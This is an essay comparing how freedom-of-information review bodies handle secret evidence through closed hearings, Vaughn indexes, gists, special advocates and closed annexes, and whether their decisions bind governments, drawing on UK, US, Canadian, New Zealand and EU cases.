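In September 2008 Jonathan Browning, a Bloomberg News journalist, asked the British government which companies had applied for licences to export goods to Iran. The business department refused, and the information commissioner ordered it to release the names. The department appealed to a tribunal and showed the commissioner material that it withheld from Browning. The commissioner then changed sides. The tribunal held a closed hearing, which neither Browning nor his barrister could attend, and heard two businessmen describe what publicity would do to exporters. Everyone who argued there wanted the names kept secret. The tribunal ruled for the department, and the Court of Appeal upheld the procedure in *Browning v Information Commissioner* (2014).

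Browning could not answer evidence he had not heard. If one of the businessmen had exaggerated, Browning had the strongest motive to find out, but he was not in the room. Reviewers who hear only from officials, case after case, may also come to see the risks as officials do. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the commissioner's change of mind was an example of this or whether the material was convincing.

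A hearing closed only to the press and the public is less troubling, because both sides can still question the witnesses. When one side has to leave, reviewers can reduce the unfairness with an index of the withheld material, a summary of the closed session, a lawyer for the absent side, or a ruling in two parts.

### An index of what the agency withheld

The index comes from a lawsuit by Robert Vaughn, the American law professor who later argued for administrative alternatives to the courts. He was studying the Civil Service Commission, which supervised how federal agencies managed their staff, and he asked for its evaluations of those agencies. The commission refused, citing exemptions for internal rules, internal memoranda, and personnel and medical files. When Vaughn sued, the commission's only evidence about what the evaluations contained was a sworn statement by the official in charge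 of them, who gave his opinion that they were exempt but did not describe them. The trial judge relied on that statement and ruled for the government.

In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back. The law put the burden of proof on the agency, but Vaughn could not contradict the agency's description of documents he had not read.

A judge could have made up for this by reading all the reports privately, but the court would then have been doing the agency's work. According to LLRX, a legal research website, the appeals court instead required an itemised index that tied each withholding to a specific exemption and a justification. In *Ellen L. Ray and William H. Schaap v. Stansfield Turner*, the same court later explained that it had wanted to reduce judges' work and make agencies carry their burden of proof.

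For the third bar in the bridge report, which hides the words "two days", an entry might read:

> Item 3 is two words in the second paragraph of page 4 of the inspection report. The inspecting engineer wrote them, and they give the time between the closure of the bridge and its reopening. The ministry is withholding them under the national security exemption because the interval would show an attacker how quickly it can repair the span. It has released the rest of the sentence, except for items 1 and 2.

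The entry does not reveal the interval, but it lets the reporter argue that an attacker could already know how long the work took, because drivers saw the bridge close and reopen.

Agencies often write worse entries than this. In 2012, almost forty years after Vaughn's case, a federal judge ordered the Federal Communications Commission to redo an index that relied on unsupported assertions, according to the US Department of Justice's list of rulings, *Vaughn Index*. In a case against the FBI, published by the legal database Justia, the judges tried to trace some of 354 documents through five sworn statements and found that the exemptions the FBI claimed for many documents differed between statements. Officials have to justify every passage separately in a good index, which takes a long time and gives them a reason to reuse stock phrases.

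Some entries would reveal the secret however carefully an official worded them. If an intelligence agency listed the messages it had intercepted from an embassy, the embassy would learn that someone was reading its messages. In *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (1979), American judges accepted that the agency could justify withholding such records in sworn statements that only the court would read. The requester, like Vaughn at the start of his case, must then contest the withholding without an itemized description of the records.

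Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records can read withheld records in private and give the requester an index of them. When an appeals officer orders an in camera inspection, the agency seals the records and delivers them to the office, which stores them in a secure location. The officer reads each record and decides which ones the public may see. The officer may also require the agency to provide an index. The requester receives a copy of the index but not the records, so the office warns agencies not to accidentally reveal the records' contents in the index. If either side appeals within 30 days, the office transfers the records to the court, so the judges can read what the officer read without asking the agency to produce it again.

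The main drawback of the Pennsylvania procedure is delay. The office ordinarily inspects records only if the requester has agreed to extend the deadline for its ruling. A requester may therefore have to choose between a quick ruling and a ruling by someone who has read the record.

### A summary of the closed session

A gist is a summary of the secret evidence, given to the side that could not hear it. Browning's tribunal gave him one during the hearing so that his barrister could respond. He learned that major British banks had withdrawn their services from both witnesses because the two men traded with Iran, although the trade was lawful. Other banks had turned them away, and one man had ended up routing payments through a foreign bank to disguise their source. Both men feared that the United States would blacklist their companies. The tribunal held back only the witnesses' names and the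 names and nature of their businesses, which might have identified them.

With a gist, the excluded side can challenge the reasoning much more easily than the facts. Browning could use this one to argue about whether the harm outweighed the public interest in the names, but not to find out whether the two companies were typical or whether the banks had other reasons for dropping them.

The Court of Appeal said that if a tribunal excludes both a party and the party's lawyer, it must disclose as much as it can about what happened in their absence. The 2012 guidance already told judges to explain beforehand what the closed session would involve, and suggested asking the excluded party for questions to put to the other side. Before the session ends, the judge discusses with those present what the summary of it can include. In *Davies v The Information Commissioner* (2019), the Upper Tribunal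 added that the tribunal should invite the requester back into the room for an explanation. It also held that a tribunal cannot drop an issue just because someone conceded it in closed session, since the requester had no chance to object.

Tribunals still make mistakes when explaining the closed procedure to the side kept outside. In *Wilson v ICO* (2026), an Upper Tribunal case, the lower tribunal had decided an appeal on paper without properly telling the requester how that procedure would work, so he could not make an informed choice between a paper decision and an oral hearing.

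A gist takes little work to write, but it can arrive late. In a case recorded by Open Court Data, the requester appealed in June 2025, received a partly redacted copy of a confidential annex in December, and did not get the gist until February 2026.

### A lawyer who may see the record

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret material and argues for the excluded side. Britain has used them since 1997. The High Court's *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026) describes the system. The government's law officers appoint the advocate, who represents the excluded person's interests but takes no instructions from them. After reading the secret material, the advocate may not freely discuss the case with the excluded person. In some early terrorism cases, the detainees refused to take part because they distrusted these lawyers. Since a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, excluded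 people have almost always chosen their own advocate from lawyers with clearance.

Lord Dyson described the main weakness of special advocates in *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case brought by men who alleged that British agencies had been complicit in their detention and ill-treatment abroad. A detainee might be able to explain an incriminating document, but the advocate cannot show it to him. Lord Dyson added that little is lost when the excluded person knows nothing about the matters in the secret material. Most people who request records are in that position. A reporter seeking records of a bridge inspection she did not attend, for example, has few facts to offer an advocate. Special advocates may therefore work better in disputes over records than in the national security cases for which Parliament created them.

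Tribunals that hear records disputes seldom use a special advocate, however. One tribunal said that a few cases might need one "despite the extra expense", but that the commissioner's lawyer could usually test the authority's evidence. The Court of Appeal approved this reasoning in *Browning*, but it is a weak answer to Browning himself, because the commissioner in his case had joined the authority's side. A stronger answer is that the tribunal was itself a specialist body and said it had tested the businessmen's evidence with some care.

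Browning had asked for his own barrister, Philip Coppel, to attend the closed session on a promise of confidentiality. The tribunal believed that Coppel would keep the promise but still refused. It relied on the reasoning in an earlier decision that a lawyer can give information away through a slip of the tongue, a facial expression or a sudden change of approach. Lawyers who often act for the same campaign group would also build up knowledge that the public has no right to, and their advice would reflect it. And if a trustworthy lawyer could see the record, it would be hard to refuse a trustworthy requester who had no lawyer. The Court of Appeal held that a tribunal may exclude the lawyer as long as it can test the material and explain its decision fairly without the lawyer's help.

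Courts are more willing to restrict who sees documents when the secrets are commercial. In intellectual property cases, judges commonly set up a "confidentiality ring", a group of named people who may see documents withheld from one or more of the parties, at least in the early stages. But Lord Dyson knew of no such case that had gone to trial with one side relying on evidence the other could not see.

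Special advocates also depend on the government for practical support, and *Al-Libi* shows that this can cause serious problems. The claimant, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, alleges that MI5 and MI6 sent questions for his interrogators when they knew, or ought to have known, that he was being tortured. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had kept secret files from an earlier case and used them to argue for wider disclosure in his. In December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure. MI6 pressed for the files, and its lawyers discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator.

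On 20 January 2026, three government employees went to her chambers while she was out, and the staff there let them in. They opened her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the three was on the legal team defending the government against her client.

The High Court found that the visit was not unlawful and that MI6 had not acted for an improper purpose, because it had genuine security reasons for wanting the files back. Nobody on the opposing side had read them, and the government returned them in February. But the judge called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate" and found no basis for criticism of Toney. The office that supports special advocates, whose staff work for the government's legal department, should have resisted the demand. The judge also held that an advocate needs permission to use secret documents from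 one case in another, which limits how much experienced advocates can use what they learned in earlier cases.

The supply of willing advocates is another weak point. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that in April 2024, 25 of them, including most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the attorney general that they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. The threat was serious because, under the rules for civil cases, ministers cannot rely on secret material at a contested hearing until a special advocate is in place. The next month, the government responded to an independent review that had reported in 2022. In *Washed-up* (2024), McCullough, a special advocate, objected that the response rejected some of the review's important recommendations. Closed procedures still continued. The Ministry of Justice's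 *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists 13 applications to use them in civil cases in the year to June 2025, and 16 court declarations allowing them.

### Open reasons and a closed annex

Reviewers who rely on secret evidence may be unable to explain their decision without revealing that evidence. They can publish as much of their reasoning as possible and put the rest in a closed annex for the record-holder and any court that hears an appeal.

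In *Davies*, a man had complained about a government consultation on rail penalty fares and asked for officials' emails about his complaint. The Cabinet Office withheld them, arguing that disclosure could inhibit frank advice. The first tribunal agreed after a closed session and gave only open reasons, which did not adequately explain its conclusion. The Upper Tribunal held that a closed procedure does not weaken the duty to give reasons, and that a tribunal must write closed reasons if open ones are not enough. It accepted that closed reasons would not help the requester understand the result, but writing them forces a tribunal to think its decision through and lets an appeal court check the reasoning for mistakes. The Upper Tribunal then found the government's view of the harm unreasonable, so the requester won on that point without having seen the emails.

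He still had to decide to appeal without knowing what the emails said. In *Al Rawi*, Lord Brown warned that lawyers would struggle to advise excluded clients on whether to settle or appeal. The annex also requires extra work and secure storage, and the public may never learn how the reviewers applied the law to the most sensitive facts. Judges can sometimes avoid using an annex. In *Al-Libi*, the judge considered secret evidence about the visit to the advocate's chambers but stated all his conclusions in a public judgment.

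### When the record is itself the dispute

The UK Supreme Court refused to allow a closed procedure in *Al Rawi*. The government held up to 250,000 potentially relevant documents and wanted to file a secret defence, which special advocates would answer. Under the ordinary rule, public interest immunity, a judge decides whether a document must stay secret, and if it must, neither side can use it at trial. With a closed procedure, the government could have won on documents the claimants never saw. Lord Dyson added that only the government would know whether the secret documents helped its case, so only the government would know when to ask for such a procedure.

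Lord Clarke disagreed, arguing that judges should have the power in exceptional cases, since the alternative might be to throw out a claim that no court could try fairly without the secret documents. The majority held that only Parliament could make so large a change, much as Japan's Supreme Court had left private inspection by judges to the Diet. Parliament made that change in 2013, for civil cases in the High Court and above. *Al Rawi* therefore settled who may introduce a closed procedure in ordinary civil cases, and Parliament was free to reject the judges' doubts about its fairness. According to Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*, the Supreme Court also allowed judges in 2018 to review a lower court's decision in closed session if that court had lawfully used a closed procedure.

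The Court of Appeal accepted a closed procedure in *Browning*, although no statute or rule expressly provided for one in records disputes. The tribunal's general rules let it exclude anyone whose presence would defeat the purpose of a hearing. If Browning had attended, he would have learned which companies had applied for licences, and the tribunal would have had nothing left to decide. In most other closed cases, disclosure would not end the dispute. The *Al Rawi* claimants would still have needed a trial after reading the secret documents, and would have been better prepared for it. *Freedom of Information and Closed Proceedings* (2014), a law journal article, draws the same distinction.

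The Court of Appeal also relied on the tribunal's role. The tribunal investigates whether the authority has applied the access law properly, so it depends less than an ordinary court on the two sides to bring out the facts. The same could be said of Japan's closed panels.

This defence of closed procedure covers only the withheld record and anything that would reveal it, not everything a record-holder might prefer to say in private. The businessmen's troubles with their banks were not on the list Browning requested, and the tribunal could describe them publicly once it removed identifying details. If the transport ministry wanted to explain in closed session how saboteurs choose their targets, the reviewers should ask which parts would reveal the withheld words and let the reporter hear the rest.

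When even the existence of a record is secret, reviewers may have nothing they can safely tell the requester. In *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered a man's complaint that the authorities were intercepting his communications. A British tribunal had examined the complaint in private and told him only that it had made no determination in his favour. That answer could mean that nobody had intercepted his communications, or that the interception was lawful. He argued that the tribunal could have given him redacted documents or a summary, or appointed a special advocate.

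The court started from the principle that a tribunal's procedure must make up for the limits it places on one side. It found the British procedure adequate because anyone could complain without producing evidence, the tribunal could demand every relevant document, and a successful complainant would learn what the tribunal had found. The court assumed, without deciding, that the right to a fair hearing applied to such complaints. It also agreed with the government that redacted documents or a special advocate would have revealed whether any interception had taken place.

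That conclusion is convincing for the documents but less so for the advocate. The government itself argued that complainants could infer something from the appointment of an advocate unless every complainant had one. A tribunal could avoid the problem by appointing one in every case, as the US Data Protection Review Court does, though it would then have to pay lawyers to argue many complaints in which nobody had intercepted anything.

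## When does a review body's opinion bind?

The RTI Rating gives a country two points if its review body's decisions are binding and none if they are not. Afghanistan gets two points, as does Antigua and Barbuda. In Antigua and Barbuda, if an authority doesn't carry out the commissioner's decision, a court treats the failure as contempt. Under Afghanistan's statute, the commission's decisions are final, but if an institution ignores one, the article quoted in the RTI Rating only lets the commission "notify the competent authorities in writing".

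The score combines the answers to four questions: whether the record-holder must act on the reviewers' conclusion, who can set the conclusion aside, which side has to go to court if they still disagree, and who steps in if the record-holder does nothing. If the reviewers of the bridge report conclude that the ministry should release the words "two days", and the ministry still believes that they would help a saboteur, what happens next depends on the country.

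### An opinion that requires only a reply

In France, as in Japan, the ministry could still withhold the words, because CADA's opinions are advisory. The French code on relations between the public and the administration gives the ministry one month to tell the commission what it intends to do, but the ministry doesn't have to justify its intention. If it says nothing, the law treats its silence as a refusal two months after the reporter applied to CADA, and she can then go to an administrative court.

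A duty to reply is modest, but it prevents a ministry from leaving an opinion unanswered indefinitely. If the ministry refuses, the reporter has a decision she can challenge in court, though she still has to bring the lawsuit and pay for it. The commission can also count how often administrations reject its opinions.

Canada used a similar model until 2019. Its information commissioner could recommend that an institution release a record. If the institution declined, the commissioner could, with the complainant's consent, ask the Federal Court to order release. In June 2014, for example, the commissioner sued the Toronto Port Authority over parts of the minutes of a 2008 audit committee meeting, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Court proceedings* (2015).

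The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Strengthening oversight* (2015) criticised this model because the court could review only refusals to disclose, although the commissioner could investigate much else. The court also heard each case from the beginning, and institutions sometimes cited exemptions there that they had not cited before. An institution therefore had little reason to give the commissioner its full arguments, since it could still make them if the case went to court.

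### A recommendation that becomes a duty

New Zealand's ombudsmen also make recommendations, but these can become binding under the *Official Information Act 1982*. The agency, and each officer and employee to whom a recommendation applies, comes under "a public duty to observe that recommendation" on the 21st working day after the ombudsman makes it. The government can prevent this only by acting before the 21st day through an Order in Council, a formal order that the governor-general makes on the cabinet's advice.

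The Act discourages the government from using this override. The government must state its reasons and the grounds for them in the order, publish the order in the official gazette, and lay it before Parliament. It may rely only on reasons that the ombudsman has already considered, so a cabinet defending the bridge redactions could not switch its argument from sabotage to the contractor's trade secrets. The requester can challenge the order in the High Court, and the government pays her legal costs even if she loses, unless the court thinks she had no reasonable basis for the challenge.

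Until 1987 the override was much easier because the responsible minister could veto a recommendation alone, even after making the original refusal, and could give new reasons for the veto. Geoffrey Palmer, the justice minister who introduced the change, called this veto the fundamental weakness of the original Act, according to Papers Past's *Ministers to lose veto power to Cabinet*.

The New Zealand Law Commission's *Review of the Official Information Act* (1997) reports that ministers vetoed 14 of the ombudsmen's 92 recommendations between July 1983 and April 1987. The veto then passed to the cabinet, which vetoed none of the more than 100 recommendations the ombudsmen made in the following decade. Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia, states that the cabinet has never used the power.

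The change in the rule is one of several possible explanations. The Law Commission thought a principal reason was that attitudes to the Act had changed as officials got used to it. It also mentioned the risk of a public reaction, the likely legal costs and the short deadline. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but several of them come from the design of the override.

The government can also stop the ombudsman from recommending release in the first place. If the prime minister certifies that release would be likely to prejudice security, defence or international relations, the ombudsman can only ask the agency to reconsider. The attorney-general can issue a similar certificate to protect criminal investigations. A count of vetoes would miss these certificates because there is no recommendation to veto, and the section that creates them does not require the government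 to publish them.

Enforcement is the weak part of the New Zealand model. The Act creates a duty to comply but no special procedure for dealing with an agency that neither obtains a veto nor complies. According to the Law Commission, the first such case was in the ombudsmen's 1994 report, when a school principal ignored a recommendation to give information to a group of parents. The ombudsmen turned to the solicitor-general, the government's senior non-political lawyer, and the principal agreed to release the information before the proceedings ended. Three public health enterprises then ignored recommendations to release salary information, but complied after the solicitor-general sued. In a 2025 report quoted by the blog No Right Turn (2025), the departing chief ombudsman, Peter Boshier, cited this power to answer critics who called his office toothless.

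A requester can also sue to enforce the duty if a ministry simply ignores the recommendation, but the government is not bound to pay the requester's legal costs, as it would be if the cabinet had openly vetoed the recommendation. The Law Commission saw no justification for the difference. An agency can also ask a court to review the recommendation, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so. The Commission proposed a limit of 20 working days.

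In 2010 the Law Commission recommended abolishing the cabinet's veto, according to *New Zealand*, a country page on freedominfo.org. The veto is still in the Act.

### A decision that a minister can cancel

In Britain, if the information commissioner decides that the transport ministry must release the two words, the ministry must comply or appeal to a tribunal. But under section 53 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a cabinet minister or the attorney general can override a decision against a government department by signing a certificate stating that, in his or her reasonable opinion, the department was entitled to refuse. The minister has 20 working days to do so, must lay the certificate before Parliament and must normally give the requester reasons. Ministers used this veto seven times between 2009 and early 2014, twice to withhold the minutes of cabinet meetings about the invasion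 of Iraq.

The UK Supreme Court narrowed the power in *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015). In April 2005, Rob Evans, a reporter at the *Guardian*, had asked seven departments for seven months of their correspondence with Prince Charles. The departments refused, the commissioner largely agreed, and Evans appealed. After hearing evidence over several days, the Upper Tribunal ruled in September 2012 that he was entitled to the letters in which the prince had argued for particular causes. The tribunal found a strong public interest in knowing how the heir to the throne tried to influence ministers.

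The departments did not appeal. The next month, the attorney general, Dominic Grieve, issued a certificate. He argued that the letters were part of the prince's preparation for becoming king, and that publishing them could damage the appearance of political neutrality he would need on the throne. The tribunal had already considered and rejected these arguments.

The Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the certificate was invalid, but the five judges gave two different reasons. Lord Neuberger, writing for three of the five, started from the constitutional principles that the government may not set aside a court's decision and that the courts can review what the government does. Only a very clearly worded statute could reverse both, and he thought section 53 was not clear enough. On his reading, a minister could not override a tribunal merely because he weighed the same evidence differently.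 The minister would need a further reason, such as a material change of circumstances or a serious flaw in the tribunal's decision.

Lord Mance and Lady Hale accepted that a minister could disagree with a tribunal about the balance of public interests, but only for solid, properly explained reasons. They said that rejecting the tribunal's findings of fact or law would need a much stronger justification, and that the attorney general had in effect rejected such findings without one.

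Lord Hughes and Lord Wilson dissented. They thought that Parliament had plainly given ministers the power to disagree, and that the majority's reading made that power almost useless. Their objection has force because the Act lets a certificate cancel a decision notice and allows time to issue one after an appeal, so Parliament must have expected ministers to reject some decisions that a tribunal had already considered. Lord Neuberger answered that Parliament had not made clear that disagreement alone was enough.

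The government published 27 of the letters in May 2015, ten years after Evans asked for them. By then Parliament had changed the law so that later requests for the heir's letters would fail automatically. In 2016 ministers announced that they would use the veto only against the commissioner's decisions, before any tribunal had ruled. *Evans* therefore protects a requester best once a tribunal has heard the evidence.

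A British decision that nobody overrides can still be hard to enforce, because judges reserve findings of contempt of court for serious breaches. Solicitors Journal's *John Mitchell v Environment Agency* (2026) describes how a tribunal gave the agency 35 days in December 2024 to answer a request about a waste plant. The agency did not complete all its searches in time and blamed human error. The judge found that this could be contempt, but refused to send the case to the Upper Tribunal for punishment. The delay was not deliberate, and the late searches had found no further records.

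### An order that stands unless a court changes it

Canada gave its information commissioner the power to make orders in 2019, and ministers have never been able to veto them. The commissioner can order an institution to release a record, reconsider a refusal or answer by a certain date. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, the institution's only options under the Act are to comply or apply to the Federal Court. The attorney general can still end an investigation with a security certificate, but cannot use one to reject the investigation's result.

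If the transport ministry applied to the court, the order to release "two days" would not take effect until the case was over. The court would hear the dispute as a new proceeding, so the ministry could bring new evidence. The ministry would have to prove that it was entitled to refuse, and the judge could read the report. For some exemptions, including the one for defence, the judge would decide only whether the ministry had reasonable grounds for refusing. These rules are in Canada's Access to Information Act.

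The new law therefore gave the commissioner only part of what her predecessor had asked for in 2015. It moved the burden of suing from the requester to the institution. The predecessor had also wanted the court to review the commissioner's reasoning on the evidence the commissioner had seen, so that institutions could not save their arguments for court, but Parliament kept the fresh hearing. It also did not adopt the predecessor's proposal to let the commissioner register an order with the Federal Court, which would have made disobeying the order punishable as contempt.

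That omission became important when some institutions neither obeyed an order nor went to court. In such cases the commissioner, Caroline Maynard, has to ask the Federal Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes a public official perform a legal duty. On 17 July 2023 she ordered the minister of national defence to answer a request by 30 November. He did not, and she applied for the writ in December. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Information Commissioner of Canada v. Minister of National Defence*, the court dismissed the case as moot on 8 January 2025, because there was no longer a live dispute, and awarded her costs of 4,500 Canadian dollars. The dismissal came more than a year after the minister's deadline, although the order had been binding throughout.

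By March 2025 Maynard had made eight such applications, six of them against the defence minister. In her *Letter to the President of the Treasury Board (March 2025)* (2025), she called them a waste of judicial resources. She added that before the 2019 reform she had suggested measures to ensure compliance, and that the government had told her they were unnecessary. She made a ninth application in November 2025 against the health minister, who had fully carried out the order by March 2026. According to openparliament.ca, Maynard told members of parliament that ignored orders seemed to be "less of an issue now" because institutions had seen her use the writ.

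Most Canadian orders concern late responses rather than redactions. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 340 orders, of which 288 were about lateness and 52 about refusals. The commissioner typically orders an institution to answer the request, which the Act already requires.

Institutions made 22 applications to the court that year, only four of which concerned refusals. In the other 18, the institution disputed its deadline for answering, and institutions usually dropped such cases once they had answered. Because an application suspends the order, an institution can gain a few more months by filing one. Even so, in 69% of the disputes over extensions, the institution answered between two months and two years before the end of the extension it had originally claimed.

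Mexico's law bound the government more strictly. Requesters could challenge the transparency institute's decisions in court, but the decisions were final for public bodies. The only exception was that the government's legal adviser could challenge a decision on national security grounds. Mexico abolished the institute in 2025, which shows that a government with enough votes in the legislature can remove a reviewer even if it cannot overturn the reviewer's decisions.

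### Decisions that only the president can reverse

In the United States, the authority to classify national security information comes from the president. Two review bodies have made decisions about secret records that agencies could appeal only to the president.

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel began work in 1996 and now operates under an executive order of 2009. Anyone may ask an agency to review a classified document for release. If the agency refuses and then rejects an internal appeal, the requester can take the case to the panel. Its members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the national security adviser's staff. The CIA can add a member when a case involves its information. The panel reads the document and decides which passages should stay classified.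 An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the president. The requester has no comparable appeal and cannot ask a court to review the decision.

The panel has declassified all or part of roughly two-thirds of the documents it has ruled on since 1996, a surprisingly high share for a group made up largely of the agencies that classify documents. The cases are not a random sample, since requesters choose which refusals to appeal, and a partial release may add only a few lines. Even so, officials with full clearance often concluded that another agency had kept too much secret.

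In 2003 an order by President George W. Bush let the director of central intelligence block the panel from declassifying intelligence information unless the panel appealed to the president and won. President Obama's 2009 order removed that power. The president had the last word under both orders, but under Bush's the information stayed secret if nobody appealed.

The Assassination Records Review Board had a narrower task and more independence. Congress created it in 1992 to decide which records about the murder of President Kennedy the public could see. Its five members came from outside the government, and the president nominated them from candidates who included historians and archivists suggested by their professional associations. The law presumed that every record should be released, so an agency that wanted to postpone release had to show the board clear and convincing evidence of harm.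 Only the president could overrule the board on the executive branch's records. He had to make that decision himself and certify his reasons in an unclassified document within 30 days.

Between 1994 and 1998, the board voted on more than 27,000 documents that agencies had previously redacted. The agencies agreed to release more than 33,000 others without a vote. These agreed releases may be the better evidence of the board's power, because once agencies had learned from early decisions which arguments would fail, they had little reason to make them again. In 1995 the FBI appealed several decisions to President Clinton, but then withdrew the appeals.

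The board could also postpone the release of sensitive passages. The law required the government to release everything by October 2017 unless the president certified that continued secrecy was necessary. The president's power to withhold records had little effect while the board existed, but Presidents Trump and Biden both used it to keep some records back after the deadline, until Trump ordered the release of the rest in 2025.

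### Why European judges asked for binding power

European judges have treated the power to make binding decisions as part of what makes a reviewer of secret government activity adequate. Companies can freely send Europeans' personal data to another country if the European Commission finds that the data will have protection essentially equivalent to that in the European Union. The Court of Justice struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance did not meet European standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

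The 2020 judgment, known as *Schrems II*, arose from a complaint against Facebook by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. It concerned the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let Europeans complain about American surveillance to an ombudsperson in the State Department. The Court concluded that this office did not satisfy the right to an effective remedy before a tribunal. The ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state and had no special protection against dismissal, and nothing in the arrangement showed that the ombudsperson could make decisions that bound the intelligence agencies. The Court also objected to the breadth of the surveillance itself, so a stronger ombudsperson might not have saved the Privacy Shield.

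The Court's demand makes most sense for people who have no other remedy. A French requester who no longer trusts an administration can take CADA's opinion to a judge, and she knows which document she wants. A person who suspects secret surveillance usually cannot prove it took place, so if the agency may reject the reviewer's conclusion, that person has almost nothing to take to court.

The United States responded in October 2022 with an executive order, under which the attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court. An official in the office of the director of national intelligence first investigates a complaint. The complainant can then apply to the court, where three judges with access to the secret file review the case and hear from a special advocate. The attorney general appoints the judges from outside the government for renewable four-year terms and may remove them only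 for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. The court's decisions bind the intelligence agencies and can require them to delete data.

Whatever the judges find, the court tells the complainant only that it either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy. The court has the binding power that the ombudsperson lacked, but uses it to correct the agencies' conduct, not to release records. It is also part of the executive branch, and a future president could revoke the order it depends on.

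Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, challenged the new arrangement in a personal capacity. The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). It held that the American court was independent enough because of the limits on dismissing its judges and the ban on improper influence by the attorney general and the agencies. It also relied on the European Commission's duty to keep monitoring the arrangement and to suspend it if American law changes.

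The General Court judged the arrangement as it stood when the Commission approved it in July 2023, so the ruling settles little about what American governments have done since. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the Commission's approval (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal does not suspend the framework, so companies can rely on it unless the Court of Justice rules against it.

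### Should the reviewers have the last word?

The argument for binding power is largely about who has to sue. If the opinion is advisory, a ministry that wants to withhold the two words can ignore it and leave the reporter to sue, if the reporter can afford a lawyer. If it is binding, the ministry has to sue, and may decide that two words are not worth a lawsuit. *Strengthening oversight* adds that binding power gives institutions a reason to present their full case at the start, and that they can learn from a growing body of orders what the reviewer will accept. By its count, 68% of the countries that had adopted an access law in the previous ten years and set up a specialised review body had chosen binding orders.

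Binding power is also meant to bring finality, which depends on how courts review the decision. In Canada, the judge considers the case afresh, so a requester who wins before the commissioner may have to win again in court.

Defenders of advisory power reply that it keeps the procedure quick, because a reviewer who cannot compel anyone has less need for formal hearings and the record-holder has less reason to contest every point. The evidence is mixed at best. New Zealand's ombudsmen took an average of 57 working days per case in the year to June 1996, but Japan's purely advisory board is much slower than Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records, whose decisions bind. Staff and caseload probably explain more of the difference than legal force does.

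The other, better argument for advisory power is that the person who bears responsibility for releasing a secret should make the decision. Nobody can undo the release, and if the secret helps someone attack the bridge, the minister will have to answer to parliament and the voters, while an unelected commissioner will not.

But this argument supports letting an elected official overrule the reviewers, not letting every record-holder ignore them. Under a purely advisory system, an official unknown to voters may reject the opinion. New Zealand's cabinet has to reject it collectively and explain the decision to Parliament, and the American president had to overrule the assassination records board personally and in writing. Both rules leave final responsibility with elected politicians but make refusal difficult enough to be rare. The risk of an irreversible mistake is also a good reason to suspend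 an order while a court considers it, as Canada does, though Canadian institutions have used the suspension mainly to gain time.

The power to override a review body's recommendation is safest when the person using it did not make the original refusal and can rely only on reasons the reviewers have already heard. Neither limit applied to New Zealand's ministers before 1987, and they rejected about one recommendation in seven.

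The table compares the arrangements, from the weakest duty on the record-holder to the strongest.

| Arrangement | Must the record-holder act? | Who can set the conclusion aside? | Who must start a legal challenge? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion with a duty to reply (France) | It must reply within a month, but may refuse | The record-holder can simply decline | The requester | A court, if the requester sues and wins |
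| Recommendation that becomes a duty (New Zealand) | Yes, from the 21st working day | The cabinet, by a published order, or a court | The agency, against the recommendation; the requester, against a veto | The solicitor-general or the requester, through a court |
| Decision subject to a minister's override (United Kingdom) | Yes, unless it appeals | A tribunal on appeal, or a minister within the limits set by *Evans* | The record-holder, against the decision; the requester, against a veto | A court, through contempt proceedings |
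| Order that stands unless a court changes it (Canada) | Yes, unless it applies to the court | The Federal Court | The institution | The Federal Court, usually after the commissioner applies for mandamus |
| Decision that only the president can reverse (the two US bodies) | Yes, unless the president intervenes | The president | The agency, by appeal to the president | The president, as head of the executive branch |

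## What makes record-holders comply in practice?

Holsen and Pasquier (2015), in *More Power to You?*, argue that a commissioner who can only recommend the release of a record is not necessarily less effective than one who can order it. They compared the commissioners in Scotland and India, whose decisions are binding, with those in Germany and Switzerland, who can only advise. Between September 2010 and March 2011 they interviewed 37 people, including commissioners' staff, officials who had faced appeals, and requesters who had brought them.

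The article's main finding is that about the same share of appeals led to disclosure in Switzerland as in Scotland. It gives neither percentage, and the comparison leaves out Germany and India because there was too little data on outcomes there. The rest of the argument is based on the interviews and on earlier research on each country.

### Orders without enforcement, and advice with some weight

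India's commission had the strongest formal powers but the worst results. The Public Cause Research Foundation, an Indian organisation, analysed more than 7,500 of its decisions and reported in 2009 that officials had eventually carried out only 20% to 30% of those that required full disclosure. The commission can fine an official who disobeys, but it cannot punish the official for contempt or recover an unpaid fine. By one count, it imposed penalties in only 0.3% of its cases between 2005 and August 2008.

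An expert whom Holsen and Pasquier interviewed described how an Indian official might reason when deciding to withhold a record. Only about one requester in twenty will appeal, the appeal may take a year, and by then the official will probably have moved to another post. If the commission still orders release, the official can ignore the order and nothing will happen. Commissioners had told the same expert that some of them avoided imposing fines because they feared the humiliation of being ignored. The commission generally did not know whether officials had obeyed its decisions, so it could hardly follow them up.

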